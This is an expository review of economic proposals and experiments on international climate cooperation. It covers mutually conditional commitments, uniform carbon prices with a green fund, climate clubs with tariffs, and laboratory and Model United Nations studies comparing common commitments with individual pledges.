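Heitzig (2025), in *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments*, lets each player submit a conditional commitment function, which gives the most she will add to her usual contribution for every combination of additions by the others. The function can rise in steps or gradually, but never fall, as the others add more.

Write aᵢ for player i's addition, a₋ᵢ for everyone else's, and cᵢ for her schedule. A set of additions is feasible if

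aᵢ ≤ cᵢ(a₋ᵢ) for every player i.

The rule selects the largest feasible set of additions and binds everyone to it. There is always a single largest set, because any two feasible sets can be combined by taking the larger of each player's two additions. Each player then faces additions from the others at least as large as before, and no player's schedule falls as the others add more, so the combined set is feasible too.

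Heitzig proved that any set of additions can be an equilibrium if it leaves no player worse off than having no agreement, and many of these sets are inefficient. If players can coordinate, though, a group will abandon an outcome whenever all its members can do better on their own. The outcomes that no group would abandon are all efficient, and economists call them the core. In some problems the core is empty.

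#### Four countries and thirty units

*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which four countries pass national laws about cutting emissions. Country A offers 1 unit of cuts for every 2 units of global cuts, up to 10. Countries B, C and D each offer 8 units if global cuts reach 30.

We find the result by starting with everyone's largest offer, which gives a total of 10 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 34. Half of that is 17, so A's schedule allows its maximum of 10, and the total is high enough for B, C and D to commit 8 each. The commitments are therefore (10, 8, 8, 8), and the countries don't need to sign a treaty.

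Without D's 8 units, the total falls from 34 to zero. The most that A, B and C offer together is 26, so B and C drop to zero. A's 10 units are then the whole total, but A promised no more than half of the total. A therefore drops to 5, which makes the total 5 and A's limit 2.5, and so on down to zero.

D can still cut its offer to 4 without causing a collapse, because the total would be exactly 30 and everyone else's commitment would stand. B and C could prevent this by demanding 34 instead of 30, but then any shortfall by any country would undo the whole agreement.

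#### Gradual schedules

One remedy is for B, C and D to reduce their cuts gradually when others do less. Suppose each of them offers a quarter of the global total, up to 8, and A's offer stays the same. With all four countries, the result is still (10, 8, 8, 8). Without D, A settles at 10 and B and C settle at 5 each.

| Most that D offers | Total with thresholds of 30 | Total with gradual schedules |
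|---|---|---|
| 8 | 34 | 34 |
| 6 | 32 | 32 |
| 4 | 30 | 28 |
| 2 | 0 | 24 |
| 0 | 0 | 20 |

This protects the agreement against accidents but gives D less reason to stay. Suppose D loses 1 for each unit of its own cuts and gains 0.3 for each unit of global cuts. With thresholds, D does best by offering 4, which leaves it with 30 × 0.3 − 4 = 5. With gradual schedules, it does best by leaving, because it still gets 20 × 0.3 = 6 without making any cuts.

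Gradual schedules can unravel too. If C also leaves, A offers at most half of the total and B at most a quarter. Their offers then add up to at most three quarters of the total, so the total must be zero. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) describes a similar collapse when players commit to match the average of the others' investments, rounded down. One player who never invests brings everyone to zero. The collapse is immediate, whereas in the token game one free rider lowered the three exact matchers' contributions gradually. Immediate collapse makes free riding self-defeating for anyone who wants the public good, but it doesn't deter a player who gets no benefit from it.

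B and C could also keep their threshold of 30 and add a fallback, such as 5 units each if the total reaches 20. Without D, A, B and C would again contribute 10, 5 and 5. As with gradual schedules, D loses less by leaving when there is a fallback.

#### Simulated negotiators

Heitzig and colleagues tested their proposal in a competition that used a simulated world economy with climate damage. Software agents represented the countries and learned by trial and error which offers to make. The results in the full simulation were mixed, and the researchers chose not to use them as evidence.

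They also tried a much simpler game with two regions. Acting alone, each region would cut its emissions by 30%, but the best cut for both is 60%. The regions can reach 60% if each offers to cut that much on condition that the average cut is 60%. The agents didn't learn to make this offer. They ended with a combined payoff of about 1.47, roughly halfway between the 1.442 they would get with no agreement and the best possible payoff of 1.496.

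The researchers suspect that the learning algorithm was at fault, since simpler learning rules had found the best outcome in earlier work. But the selection rule also contributed. It always picks the largest feasible cuts, so agents that experimented with generous offers sometimes cut more than was good for them. To reduce their cuts safely, they had to add a smaller offer before removing the large one, which was hard to learn. Governments can reason about this, which the agents couldn't, but they could still commit to too much if they misjudge their costs.

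### What the offers depend on

All these schemes require offers that bind. Kurzban et al. (2001) found that contributions could rise in a real-time game when players had a way to commit themselves. In the Heidelberg experiments, the computer carried out every commitment. Heitzig and colleagues suggest that national laws could enforce commitments between states, with citizens suing if their government fails to comply. But a parliament can repeal such a law, and not every country has courts that would rule against the government. Oechssler mentions refundable deposits as another option.

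Others must also be able to see whether a country complies. Heitzig's rule depends on what countries have bound themselves to do, which anyone can read in their laws, not on what they have done. If D passes its law but doesn't cut emissions, B and C are still bound. They could make their offers depend on measured cuts instead, but then a measurement error could end the agreement. If the four countries cut 34 units and the measurements are 12% too low, the recorded total is 29.9 and the agreement collapses. The 2023 simulations assumed full compliance, so they don't show how often this would happen.

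Countries making these offers need a common measure, since a condition such as "if the total reaches 30" means nothing unless everyone counts the same thing. Schedules can cover several kinds of action, including tariffs and payments into a fund, but each condition has to refer to something that other countries' laws also measure. Heitzig and colleagues acknowledge that countries that already act unconditionally may be at a disadvantage because they have less left to offer.

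## Why do some economists want one carbon price for all countries?

In Heitzig's example, four countries pass four laws, each with its own amounts and conditions. It would be simpler for every country to accept the same rule. The economists Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft, with the physicist David MacKay, propose a minimum carbon price under the slogan "we will if you will".

A carbon price is what an emitter pays for each tonne of carbon dioxide, through a tax or a permit. At $20 a tonne, a company makes every emissions cut that costs it less than that. Under a common price, each government would charge its own emitters at least the agreed amount, on average, and keep the money.

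### One number that binds everyone

Cramton and colleagues imagine ten identical countries. Each tonne of emissions does $5 of damage to each country, or $50 in total. Suppose also that each dollar on a country's carbon price cuts its emissions by 1 million tonnes a year. The cheapest cuts cost almost nothing and the most expensive cost as much as the carbon price. At a price of $P, the country therefore cuts P million tonnes at an average cost of $P/2 per tonne, for a total of P²/2 million dollars a year.

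If ten countries each set their own carbon price, raising the price from $5 to $6 costs a country $5.5 million and spares it only $5 million of damage, so it stops at $5. If one price binds all ten, the same increase still costs the country $5.5 million, but it avoids $50 million of damage because all ten cut their emissions further.

| Price in all ten countries | Cost to each, $ million | Damage each avoids, $ million | Net gain to each, $ million |
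|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 12.5 | 250 | 237.5 |
| $25 | 312.5 | 1,250 | 937.5 |
| $50 | 1,250 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| $75 | 2,812.5 | 3,750 | 937.5 |

Every country therefore prefers a common price of $50, which is also the efficient price. *Can Negotiating a Uniform Carbon Price Help to Internalize the Global Warming Externality?* (Weitzman, 2014) models this effect more generally. A higher common price costs a country more, but it also makes all the others cut their emissions more. If a country acts alone, the others may cut less in response.

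One way to set the common price is to have every country name a price and apply the lowest to all. Cramton and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which ten players have $10 each. A referee collects an amount equal to the lowest pledge from each player, doubles the money and shares it equally. Each $1 increase in the lowest pledge costs every player $1 and returns $2, so no player can lose by pledging all $10. Klaus Schmidt and Ockenfels later compared common commitments with individual pledges in an experiment.

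The rule works less well when countries differ. A country that suffers $1 of damage per tonne instead of $5 would name $10, and the other nine would have to accept it. A majority vote avoids this problem. Weitzman showed that a vote weighted by population comes close to the efficient price if the median country's benefit per person from cuts is close to the average. If six of the ten countries suffer $3 of damage per tonne and four suffer $8, total damage is still $50, but the majority votes for $30.

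When countries vote on a common carbon price, differences in their emissions can push the price too high. Christian Gollier and Jean Tirole, in a chapter of the collection edited by Cramton and colleagues, imagine 100 countries, only ten of which emit anything. Each tonne does $100 of damage worldwide. Four fifths of emissions would cost $50 a tonne to eliminate, and the rest would cost $200. The 90 countries with no emissions would vote for a price of $200, which is too high because eliminating the last fifth would cost more than the damage it prevents. The ten emitters would probably walk out.

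### Why not a list of emission caps?

In principle, countries could vote on a total quantity of emissions instead. If each has a fixed share of the total, voting for a tighter total also tightens everyone else's cap. Cramton and Stoft (2011), in *Global Climate Games*, agree that such a vote can lead to a cooperative outcome. But the countries must first agree on the shares, and a larger share for one means a smaller share for the others. With a price, the obvious starting point is the same price for everyone.

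Kyoto Protocol negotiators tried to find a formula for emissions caps. According to Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft (2013), in *How to Negotiate Ambitious Global Emissions Abatement*, most countries at first supported an equal percentage cut, while others proposed formulas based on population growth, income, industrial structure and many other factors. After more than two years, the chairman let each developed country name its own target. The European Union had been willing to cut emissions by 15% under a common rule but accepted 8% without one.

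This history shows that caps are hard to negotiate, but it doesn't show that a price would be easier. Weitzman himself writes of that comparison, "I cannot defend this claim rigorously". The European Commission proposed a common tax on carbon and energy in 1992, but the member states never agreed to it, even though they were close neighbours. They introduced tradable permits in 2005 instead. The two aren't directly comparable, because a tax needed every member's consent and the permits didn't.

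The argument about risk is stronger. Cramton and colleagues consider a country that expects to emit 100 million tonnes. It can promise either to limit its emissions to 90 million tonnes or to charge $20 a tonne, and it expects either promise to cost $100 million. Then its economy grows faster than expected, and without any policy it would emit 110 million tonnes. At $20 a tonne, it cuts 11 million tonnes, which costs $110 million. Under the cap, it makes the same cuts but must also spend $180 million on permits from abroad for the 9 million tonnes still above its limit. The faster growth adds $10 million to its costs with a price and $190 million with a cap.

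They call this example mild because an American forecast in 2000 put China's 2010 emissions at 1.5 billion tonnes, and the true figure was over 7 billion. But the forecast was almost certainly in tonnes of carbon, since China already emitted about 3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2000. Each tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the forecast was equivalent to 5.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and actual emissions exceeded it by roughly 30%, not 400%. That is still about three times the surprise in the example.

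But a price shifts some of the risk to the climate rather than removing it, because in the example the country emits 99 million tonnes instead of 90 million and nobody else has to make up the difference. Richard Cooper, another contributor to the 2017 collection, would raise the price after five or ten years if emissions hadn't fallen enough.

A common price also makes countries' efforts easier to compare. The United States once urged India to accept a cap that would have held India's emissions per person below the American level of 1880. With a common price, both countries would make every cut that costs less than the price, and India could still grow. But the sacrifice would still be unequal, since a poor household feels a $20 charge more than a rich one does.

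### The green fund

Cramton and Stoft (2012) accept that the gap between rich and poor countries would wreck a deal on price alone. Their remedy is a green fund that moves money from high emitters to low emitters. To avoid separate negotiations with every country, *A Strategy for International Climate Negotiations* gives a single formula for the payment per person:

payment = G × XE × P.

P is the carbon price. XE is a country's excess emissions, the tonnes it emits per person above the average of all participating countries. G is a generosity factor that is the same for every country. Countries below the average receive money, and the payments add up to zero.

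In 2011, average emissions worldwide were about 5 tonnes per person, while Americans emitted 17 and Indians 1.7. If every country joined at a price of $20 a tonne and G were 2.5%, each American would pay about $6 a year and each Indian would receive about $1.65, which comes to roughly $2 billion for India. Cramton and colleagues estimate that a $20 price would cost India about $2 billion if India's emissions fell by a tenth, so India would break even before counting any benefit from less warming.

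Because the formula includes the price, P, poor countries get more money if they vote for a higher price. Doubling the price doubles India's receipts but roughly quadruples the cost of its emissions cuts, so if we ignore the benefits of less warming, India would do best with a price of about $10 when G is 2.5% and about $20 when G is 5%. For the United States, a larger G makes each extra dollar on the price more expensive. Cramton and colleagues would therefore have the countries that would neither pay nor receive much set G first, at the level that leads to the highest agreed price.

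Some of the payments would look odd. Russia emitted 12.7 tonnes per person in 2011 and Germany 8.9, so each Russian would pay about twice as much as each German, even though Germany is richer. France, with 5.2 tonnes, would pay almost nothing. Gollier and Tirole also doubt that parliaments would vote for such visible transfers. A UN climate fund was meant to distribute $100 billion a year by 2020, but four years after its creation donors had promised it less than $10 billion in total.

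They add that a green fund removes much of the simplicity of negotiating one number. It does, but the countries would have less to fight over than if they were dividing up permits. In the earlier example, the cuts cost $100 million, while permits for 90 million tonnes are worth $1.8 billion at $20 each. A dispute over a tenth of those permits would involve $180 million, which is more than all the cuts cost.

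### Can a government undo its own carbon price?

A government could tax coal and quietly return the money to the companies that burn it. It could also overlook tax evasion, since most of the benefit of collecting the tax goes to other countries. Gollier and Tirole give these problems as a reason to prefer tradable permits, with one worldwide cap and a share for each country. Inspectors could then work out a country's emissions from the fuel it extracts and imports, minus what it exports or stores, without checking how the government limits them.

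Cramton and colleagues reply that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) or a similar body could check carbon revenues, and that anyone can see the price at a filling station. They add that an annual check finds cheating sooner than a target 15 years away. They would also count all taxes on fossil fuels, so that a government couldn't relabel an old tax as a new one. But then a country with high petrol taxes could meet much of its obligation with money it already collects for roads. As an alternative, they suggest subtracting the taxes already in place in a base year.

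Gollier and Tirole seem right that permits are easier to check than a price commitment. A country's average carbon price is its carbon revenue divided by its emissions, so checking it requires a revenue figure in addition to the emissions figure needed for permits. However, a government has more to gain from cheating under permits. If it understates its emissions, it can sell the permits it appears not to need, whereas under a price commitment the false figure only makes its average price look higher.

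Joseph Stiglitz supports a common price but wants countries to choose how they meet it, including through regulation if its effects can be measured. This flexibility could attract more countries, but it makes their efforts harder to compare. He asks how anyone would judge a country that combined strict rules with a $70 price when the agreed price was $80. He also expects fuel exporters to lose from any effective agreement, so he would start with willing countries and tax imports from the rest.

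### Countries that stay out

If one of the ten identical countries signs the agreement and names $5, everyone's price falls to $5. That country would do much better by not signing, because the other nine would agree on $45. It would then gain about $2,040 million, compared with $1,250 million if all ten joined at $50.

Scott Barrett analysed this problem in 1994. He called an agreement self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In his model, members choose whatever is best for them as a group, and they choose again if someone leaves. For the ten countries this gives:

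| Members | Members' price | Total cut, million tonnes | Gain per member, $ million | Gain per outsider, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 | – | 237.5 |
| 2 | $10 | 60 | 250 | 287.5 |
| 3 | $15 | 80 | 287.5 | 387.5 |
| 4 | $20 | 110 | 350 | 537.5 |
| 10 | $50 | 500 | 1,250 | – |

No country gains by leaving a three-member agreement, because it would get 287.5 either way. But a fourth country would get 350 by joining and 387.5 by staying out. The agreement therefore stops at three members, which raises the total cut from 50 to 80 million tonnes, far below the efficient cut of 500 million. Barrett found that large agreements can hold under other assumptions about costs and benefits, but only when full cooperation would achieve little more than countries acting alone.

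All ten countries would stay if each believed the others would go back to $5 when anyone left. But after one departure, the other nine would each gain about $1,040 million by continuing at $45 and only $237.5 million by going back to $5, so the threat isn't believable unless they bind themselves in advance. Cramton and colleagues suggest a rule that partly does this. Each country names the highest price it would accept, and the agreed price is the highest one acceptable to countries with 70% of emissions. In the example, seven countries could settle on $35, and none of them would lower its bid because that would lower the price for all seven. The other three could still free ride, and every country would prefer to be one of them.

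#### A club with tariffs

William Nordhaus proposes a climate club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Many sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, but Nordhaus calculates that members would gain from a small tariff, assuming non-members don't retaliate.

Nordhaus simulated the club in a model of the world economy and climate. Without a tariff, no region joined. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, a 2% tariff was enough to bring in every region. At $50, a tariff of 5% or more achieved over 90% of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff did little.

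The ten-country example shows why high prices are much harder to sustain. If the other nine charge P, a country gains (P − 5)²/2 million dollars by staying out. The gain is $200 million at a price of $25, about $1,010 million at $50 and $4,510 million at $100. The loss from a given tariff doesn't grow this way. Small clubs are also weak, because outsiders can trade with each other.

### What became of the idea

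Ian Parry of the IMF argued in the same collection that a moderate carbon price is often in a country's own interest, because burning less coal prevents deaths from air pollution. In 2021 he and two colleagues proposed a price floor for a few large emitters, such as China, the United States, India and the European Union. By 2030 the minimum would be $75 a tonne in advanced economies, $50 in richer emerging economies and $25 in poorer ones. Three floors are easier on poor countries than one, but governments would have to agree on which group each country belongs in, and a country could gain by arguing for a lower floor.

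The large emitters haven't adopted the floor. Since January 2026, the European Union has instead applied a border charge to imports such as steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser. Importers pay roughly what European producers pay for their emissions, minus any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. A government that introduces its own carbon price can therefore keep revenue that would otherwise go to Europe. But the charge covers only a few goods and depends on the emissions from making them, so it puts much less pressure on outsiders than Nordhaus's tariff on all imports would.

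Negotiations on a worldwide price have made little progress. In October 2025, after the United States campaigned against charging ships for their emissions, members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, postponed a decision on the charge by a year. The next month, Brazil, China, the European Union and others launched a coalition to make their carbon markets more compatible, but it doesn't commit them to a common price. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, and the remaining members still set their own targets.

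## Do common commitments outperform individual pledges in experiments?

No large group of countries has negotiated a single binding carbon price, so the claim that one would work better than separate pledges depends on experiments. Most of the experiments support the claim, provided the common commitment is binding. But the experiment with the largest effect made a common commitment easy to reach, because all the participants gained from it and wanted it set at nearly the same level.

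### Four unequal players and three kinds of deal

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, had 500 people in Munich negotiate over a common project in groups of four. In the main version, the players differed in wealth and in how much they got back for each unit that anyone invested:

| Player | Starts with | Return per unit | Earns if all invest 75 | Earns if she stays out and the others invest 80 each |
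|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.4 | 245 | 296 |
| B | 120 | 0.4 | 165 | 216 |
| C | 100 | 0.8 | 265 | 292 |
| D | 80 | 0.6 | 185 | 224 |

Each unit costs the investor 1 and returns 2.2 to the group, until the total reaches 300. Beyond that, C and D gain nothing more, so 300 is the efficient total. A selfish player acting alone invests nothing.

The players first decided whether to join the talks. Those who joined had three minutes to post proposals on a screen, and then made a final commitment. In one design, each player committed only herself, as countries do under the Paris Agreement. In another, they had to agree unanimously on a separate amount for each player, as the Kyoto negotiators tried to do. In the third, each player proposed a minimum for everyone who had joined, and the lowest proposal bound them all. Everyone then chose how much to invest, and players who had stayed out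 could invest as little as they liked. Each person played five rounds, with a new group each time.

| | Individual | Tailored common | Uniform common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined the talks | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Investment with enforcement, share of the optimum | 45% | 48% | 83% |
| Investment without enforcement | 34% | 34% | 52% |

With enforcement, players had to invest at least what they had committed, and the uniform rule raised investment by at least 35 percentage points over the other designs. Tailored talks did worse because only 43% of them produced a deal. Those deals averaged 87% of the optimum, close to the 89% that players in the uniform talks committed to.

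When commitments weren't enforced, players could break them without penalty, but the uniform rule still outperformed the other designs. Schmidt and Ockenfels add that its 52% in that condition was significantly higher than what the other designs achieved with enforcement. That comparison is less certain, because the margins are only 4 and 7 points and the test seems to treat every decision as independent, although the same people met in successive rounds. Enforcement added 31 points under the uniform rule but only 11 to 14 under the others; it achieves little when people commit to little or can't agree.

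### Why a high proposal is safe

Suppose all four players join the uniform talks, and the other three propose 50, 60 and 70. If D proposes 40, everyone invests 40 and she earns 80 − 40 + 0.6 × 160 = 136. If she proposes 50 or 75, everyone invests 50 and she earns 150. Whatever the others propose, she never does worse by proposing 75, the level she would choose for the whole group. As in the earlier game with $10 pledges, her proposal matters only if it is the lowest, and then each unit she adds costs her 1 and returns 2.4.

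An individual commitment offers no such protection, because the others are free to invest nothing.

The uniform rule protects players only if enough of them join. When every member invests one unit, A gets back 0.4 from each, for a total of 1.6 with four members, 1.2 with three and 0.8 with two. If only A and one other player join, A gets back less than it invests, so it does best to propose zero. Every player would also earn more by staying out if the other three went ahead (see the last column of the first table). Yet 82% joined, which suggests that many people will give up some money to be part of a cooperative agreement, as they did when they founded bodies that could fine them.

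The instructions for the uniform rule stated which minimum was best for each type of player, and that players could raise their proposals to that level "without risk". This would not have been true of individual commitments. The 83% therefore shows how the rule works once somebody has explained the best strategy, though a treaty organiser could give governments the same advice.

### When the players are equal

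Schmidt and Ockenfels also ran the enforced version with four identical players, who could easily see that equal amounts would be fair. Investment was 41% of the optimum with individual commitments, 58% with tailored ones and 57% with the uniform rule, so the uniform rule no longer beat tailored deals. The researchers conclude that the uniform rule did better among unequal players mainly because it gave them an obvious point to agree on.

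The agreement rate in the main version supports this explanation, but the equal-player results only partly support it. With equal players, tailored deals improved by 10 points and the uniform rule got worse by 26, but tailored talks still failed about half the time. Participation in the uniform talks fell from 82% to 63%, compared with 83% for individual commitments. So the uniform rule lost its lead mostly because fewer people joined and those who did committed to less, which ease of agreement doesn't explain. An organiser can't assume that four out of five parties will always join.

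### Students who play countries

Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022), in *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, tested the same question with students from Model United Nations clubs, who train to represent countries at mock conferences. At each of six universities in Germany and Switzerland, they randomly split 20 delegates into two committees of ten countries, which negotiated for a day. One committee set a non-binding global goal, and then each country chose its own binding cuts. The other negotiated a single carbon price that bound every country voting for it. The researchers told all delegates that emissions would rise by 40% at a price of zero, stay level at $60 a tonne and fall by 40% at $120.

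Averaged over 2030, 2040 and 2050, emissions fell by about 20% in the price committees and 5% in the pledge committees. With six conferences, that difference could be chance (p = 0.16). Considered on its own, the difference for 2050 was significant. For 2030, both kinds of committee let emissions rise by about 8%. The pledge committees announced goals as ambitious as those of the price committees, but their members' combined cuts fell short of those goals.

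More countries supported a common price (93%) than the resolution with separate pledges (80%), although Hofmann and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Delegates for Russia and Saudi Arabia worried more about other countries taxing fossil fuels than about taxing their own, so they offered their votes in return for a lower price. Their votes raised participation, but the researchers think the remaining countries would probably have set a much higher price without them.

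These results agree with the Munich experiment, but they are weaker evidence. Delegates in the price committees learned that countries had already agreed on a common price and that a border tax would protect it. This made staying out less attractive than in Munich. But the researchers didn't count extra cuts that some delegates in the price committees were willing to make, so the results may understate the advantage of a common price. The two experiments also share an author. Ockenfels helped devise the proposal that the Munich experiment tested, though he and Schmidt registered their plans in advance.

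### Minimum contributions that bind and those that don't

Other researchers have studied the lowest-proposal rule in groups that stay together. Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2022), in *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect*, combined it with a feature of the Paris Agreement, under which each new national pledge should go beyond the last. In their version of this ratchet, a player's contribution could never fall from one period to the next. Groups of four played five phases of five periods each, and the ratchet started afresh in every phase. Some groups also set a minimum for the first period of each phase. The figures below give cooperation on a scale where 0 is what selfish players would contribute and 100 is the optimum:

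| Rule | First phase | Last phase | All phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither ratchet nor minimum | 46 | 31 | 38 |
| Ratchet only | 35 | 19 | 25 |
| Ratchet and non-binding minimum | 49 | 30 | 34 |
| Ratchet and binding minimum | 42 | 55 | 49 |

The ratchet alone reduced cooperation. A player who starts high can't cut back if others exploit her, so people started low. Adding a binding minimum to the ratchet doubled cooperation, and cooperation no longer declined. The ratchet and binding minimum together raised cooperation by 11 points compared with no rules, but the evidence for that increase is borderline (p = 0.095).

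The non-binding minimum worked well at first but less well over time. When some players contributed less than the agreed minimum, the others cut back too. This casts doubt on how long unenforced commitments would have lasted in Munich, where people played only five rounds and changed groups after each. The 52% achieved in Munich is close to the 49% that Alt and colleagues found in the first phase, before their groups had learned who would comply.

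Even a binding minimum can settle at a low level. Hofmann and colleagues describe an experiment by Astrid Dannenberg, Andreas Lange and Bodo Sturm (2014) in which everyone had to take part and contribute at least the lowest amount anyone proposed. The minimum rose over time to near the optimum in about 60% of groups, but stayed low throughout in the rest. Compulsory membership therefore also has a drawback, because a player who would rather have stayed out can keep the minimum low for everyone.

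### Reviewing pledges, vetoing them and splitting them up

If countries insist on setting their own contributions, other changes to the procedure might still help. Under the Paris Agreement, experts and other governments review what each country has pledged and done. In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested whether a review affects behaviour. In groups of five, 195 students chose a group target, made individual pledges and then contributed up to 20 chips each. Some groups also graded each member's conduct on the German school scale from 1 to 6.

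In every version, pledges fell short of the target and contributions fell short of the pledges. Grading raised targets and pledges but produced no statistically significant increase in contributions. The largest increase was 19% (p = 0.11), when players knew that the grades would come after they had contributed. People who pledged little gave little, but some people who pledged a lot gave a lot and others gave little.

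A review has more effect if it can cancel the deal. In *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory* (Lippert and Tremewan, 2021), students in Auckland played in pairs. Each player had 12 units, and each unit contributed paid both players 0.75. In one version, the players pledged amounts and then voted. The pledges took effect only if both approved, and otherwise each player kept all 12 units. Contributions averaged 5.5 units in this version, counting rejected deals as zero, compared with 2.6 in the ordinary game. They also didn't decline over 20 rounds, even though partners changed every round.

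The vote lets a player punish a low pledge while losing little herself. If one player pledges 12, the other pledges 6, and both approve, they earn 13.5 and 19.5. If the first player votes no, she loses 1.5 and her partner loses 7.5. But each pledge depends on the other, so the result supports conditional commitments more than it supports the kind of review in the Paris Agreement, where no country can cancel another's pledge. The vote also helped less when a player might do well without a deal. When the payoff from rejection could be either 6 or 18, and players learned which only after pledging, average contributions were 3.3.

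Making smaller contributions more often seems to raise contributions even without a common commitment. In *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024) had 368 people play five rounds in fixed groups of four. People who made one decision a round contributed 31.5% of their money, while those who could add to their contribution in five steps, seeing what others had given after each, contributed 59.5%. They risked little at each step, so they could stop before anyone exploited them much. A ratchet made no significant difference in either case. The researchers didn't compare small steps with a common minimum, so it isn't clear which works better. But countries that can't agree on a common rule could still make smaller, more frequent pledges instead of one large pledge every five years.

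### Known and unknown danger lines

Groups may cooperate without a treaty rule if everyone knows exactly how much is needed to prevent a disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each, and every chip contributed paid each group member €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the players proposed a group target and made individual pledges, neither of which was binding.

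Suppose the other nine players contribute 15 chips each, or 135 in total. The tenth player's 15 chips cost her €6 and return €0.75, so she pays a net €5.25 to avoid losing €15. Contributing her share is in her own interest as long as she expects the others to contribute theirs, so the group needs to coordinate, which players can do by talking.

In another version, the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and a spin of a computerised wheel set it after everyone had contributed. Each chip above 100 reduced the risk of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each player, or €0.20 including the usual return. An expensive chip was worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to the player who paid €1 for it, so she did better by free riding, even though the disaster would be just as bad.

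| What players knew | Average contribution, chips | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce contributions, but uncertainty about the threshold cut them by about half. Of the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold, 16 gave so little that disaster was certain. When people knew the threshold, 98% contributed at least what they had pledged, but more than three quarters contributed less than their pledge when they didn't know it.

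Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that scientists can ever locate a climate threshold precisely enough for the fear of crossing it to make countries cooperate. They recommend treaties that create the same incentive in other ways, such as the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade in ozone-destroying chemicals, which penalise countries that stay out, as Nordhaus's tariff would.

### What the designs assume

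All the groups had ten members or fewer, and the lowest-proposal rule becomes riskier as groups grow. If each party has an independent 5% chance of proposing almost nothing, whether from confusion or hostility, the chance that at least one does so is 19% with four parties, 40% with ten and over 99% with a hundred. Schmidt and Ockenfels accept that unwilling countries would block progress in a worldwide agreement, and suggest starting with a club of major emitters. But a club can also be too small, since A would propose zero in a group of two.

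The Munich experiment also suited a common rule because the players bargained over a single number and wanted similar values. C and D wanted a minimum of 75, while A and B wanted 80, the highest the rule allowed, so A and B lost very little under the lowest proposal. A player who wanted a much lower minimum could have held everyone to it, like the country that would name $10 in the carbon-price example. Parties that have to limit several things at once would first have to agree on how to combine them into one number, which the Munich players did not have to do.

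None of the main experiments gave players a reason to want others to do badly. In the Munich experiment, player A starts with twice as much as player C, but if everyone invests 75, A ends with 245 and C with 265. A gains 45, which is enough reason to invest if she cares only about her own earnings. If she wants the largest possible lead over C, she will propose zero and bind all four players to it. Competition reduced cooperation in a climate game run by Mokos (2024).

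Finally, players in the enforced version could refuse to join the talks but couldn't leave an agreement afterwards. If A could withdraw while the other three went on investing 75 each, she would save 75 and lose only 30. A government can often withdraw from a treaty legally, as Canada did from the Kyoto Protocol. The rule protects a party from contributing more than the others have promised, but not from others leaving after it has contributed.

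## Do states behave like the people in these experiments?

The people in these experiments decided for themselves and kept what they earned. A government decides for millions of others, so a preference for matching affects its policy only if the people who shape that policy act on it. Voters may want their country to do its share only when other countries do theirs. Ministers and negotiators may like to reciprocate, as many of the students in experiments do. Governments may also match each other out of self-interest, even if no one involved has a preference for matching.

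### What voters want on climate

Most people tell pollsters that their country's effort against climate change shouldn't depend on what other countries do. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) analyses two polls that together covered 26 countries. In a 2009 poll of Americans and Europeans, 79% wanted to do as much as possible against climate change even if other countries did less, and 21% wanted to do only as much as others. In the other poll, which covered 16 countries, 86% wanted their country to act whether or not the rest of the world reached an agreement. Only 8% wanted it to act only if others did, far below the half to two thirds of people who match others' contributions in most laboratory samples.

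Tingley and Tomz also asked 708 American online workers what the United States should do in five situations, ranging from a large increase in other countries' use of fossil fuels to a large decrease. This resembles the strategy method, but without money. Of the respondents, 55% gave the same answer in every situation, 23% consistently followed other countries and 5% did the opposite. On a scale where 100 means a large American cut, the average answer was 53 if others kept their use constant, 64 if they cut it a little and over 70 if they cut it a lot. The average didn't fall when others increased their use. The survey may understate how many people follow good examples, because 35% chose a large cut every time and couldn't go higher, though they could have retaliated against increases and didn't.

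Respondents gave up nothing by giving these answers. Reciprocity is easier to find when the question states a cost. Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, found that 53% of people in France, Germany and Britain supported a national carbon tax if their country acted alone, and 59% if other major economies joined in. A second experiment, which included Americans, varied what each policy would cost households at home and abroad. The highest domestic cost reduced support by 25 points when other countries paid very little and by 21 points when they paid a lot. Support rose further when the costs matched exactly. So people did reciprocate, but high costs abroad offset only about a sixth of the support lost to the highest domestic cost.

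Even that may not all be reciprocity. People may favour joint action because they expect it to achieve more. Joint action still added 5 points when the researchers told people that the tax would avoid most of the damages from climate change, but it made no difference when they said the tax would avoid only a few.

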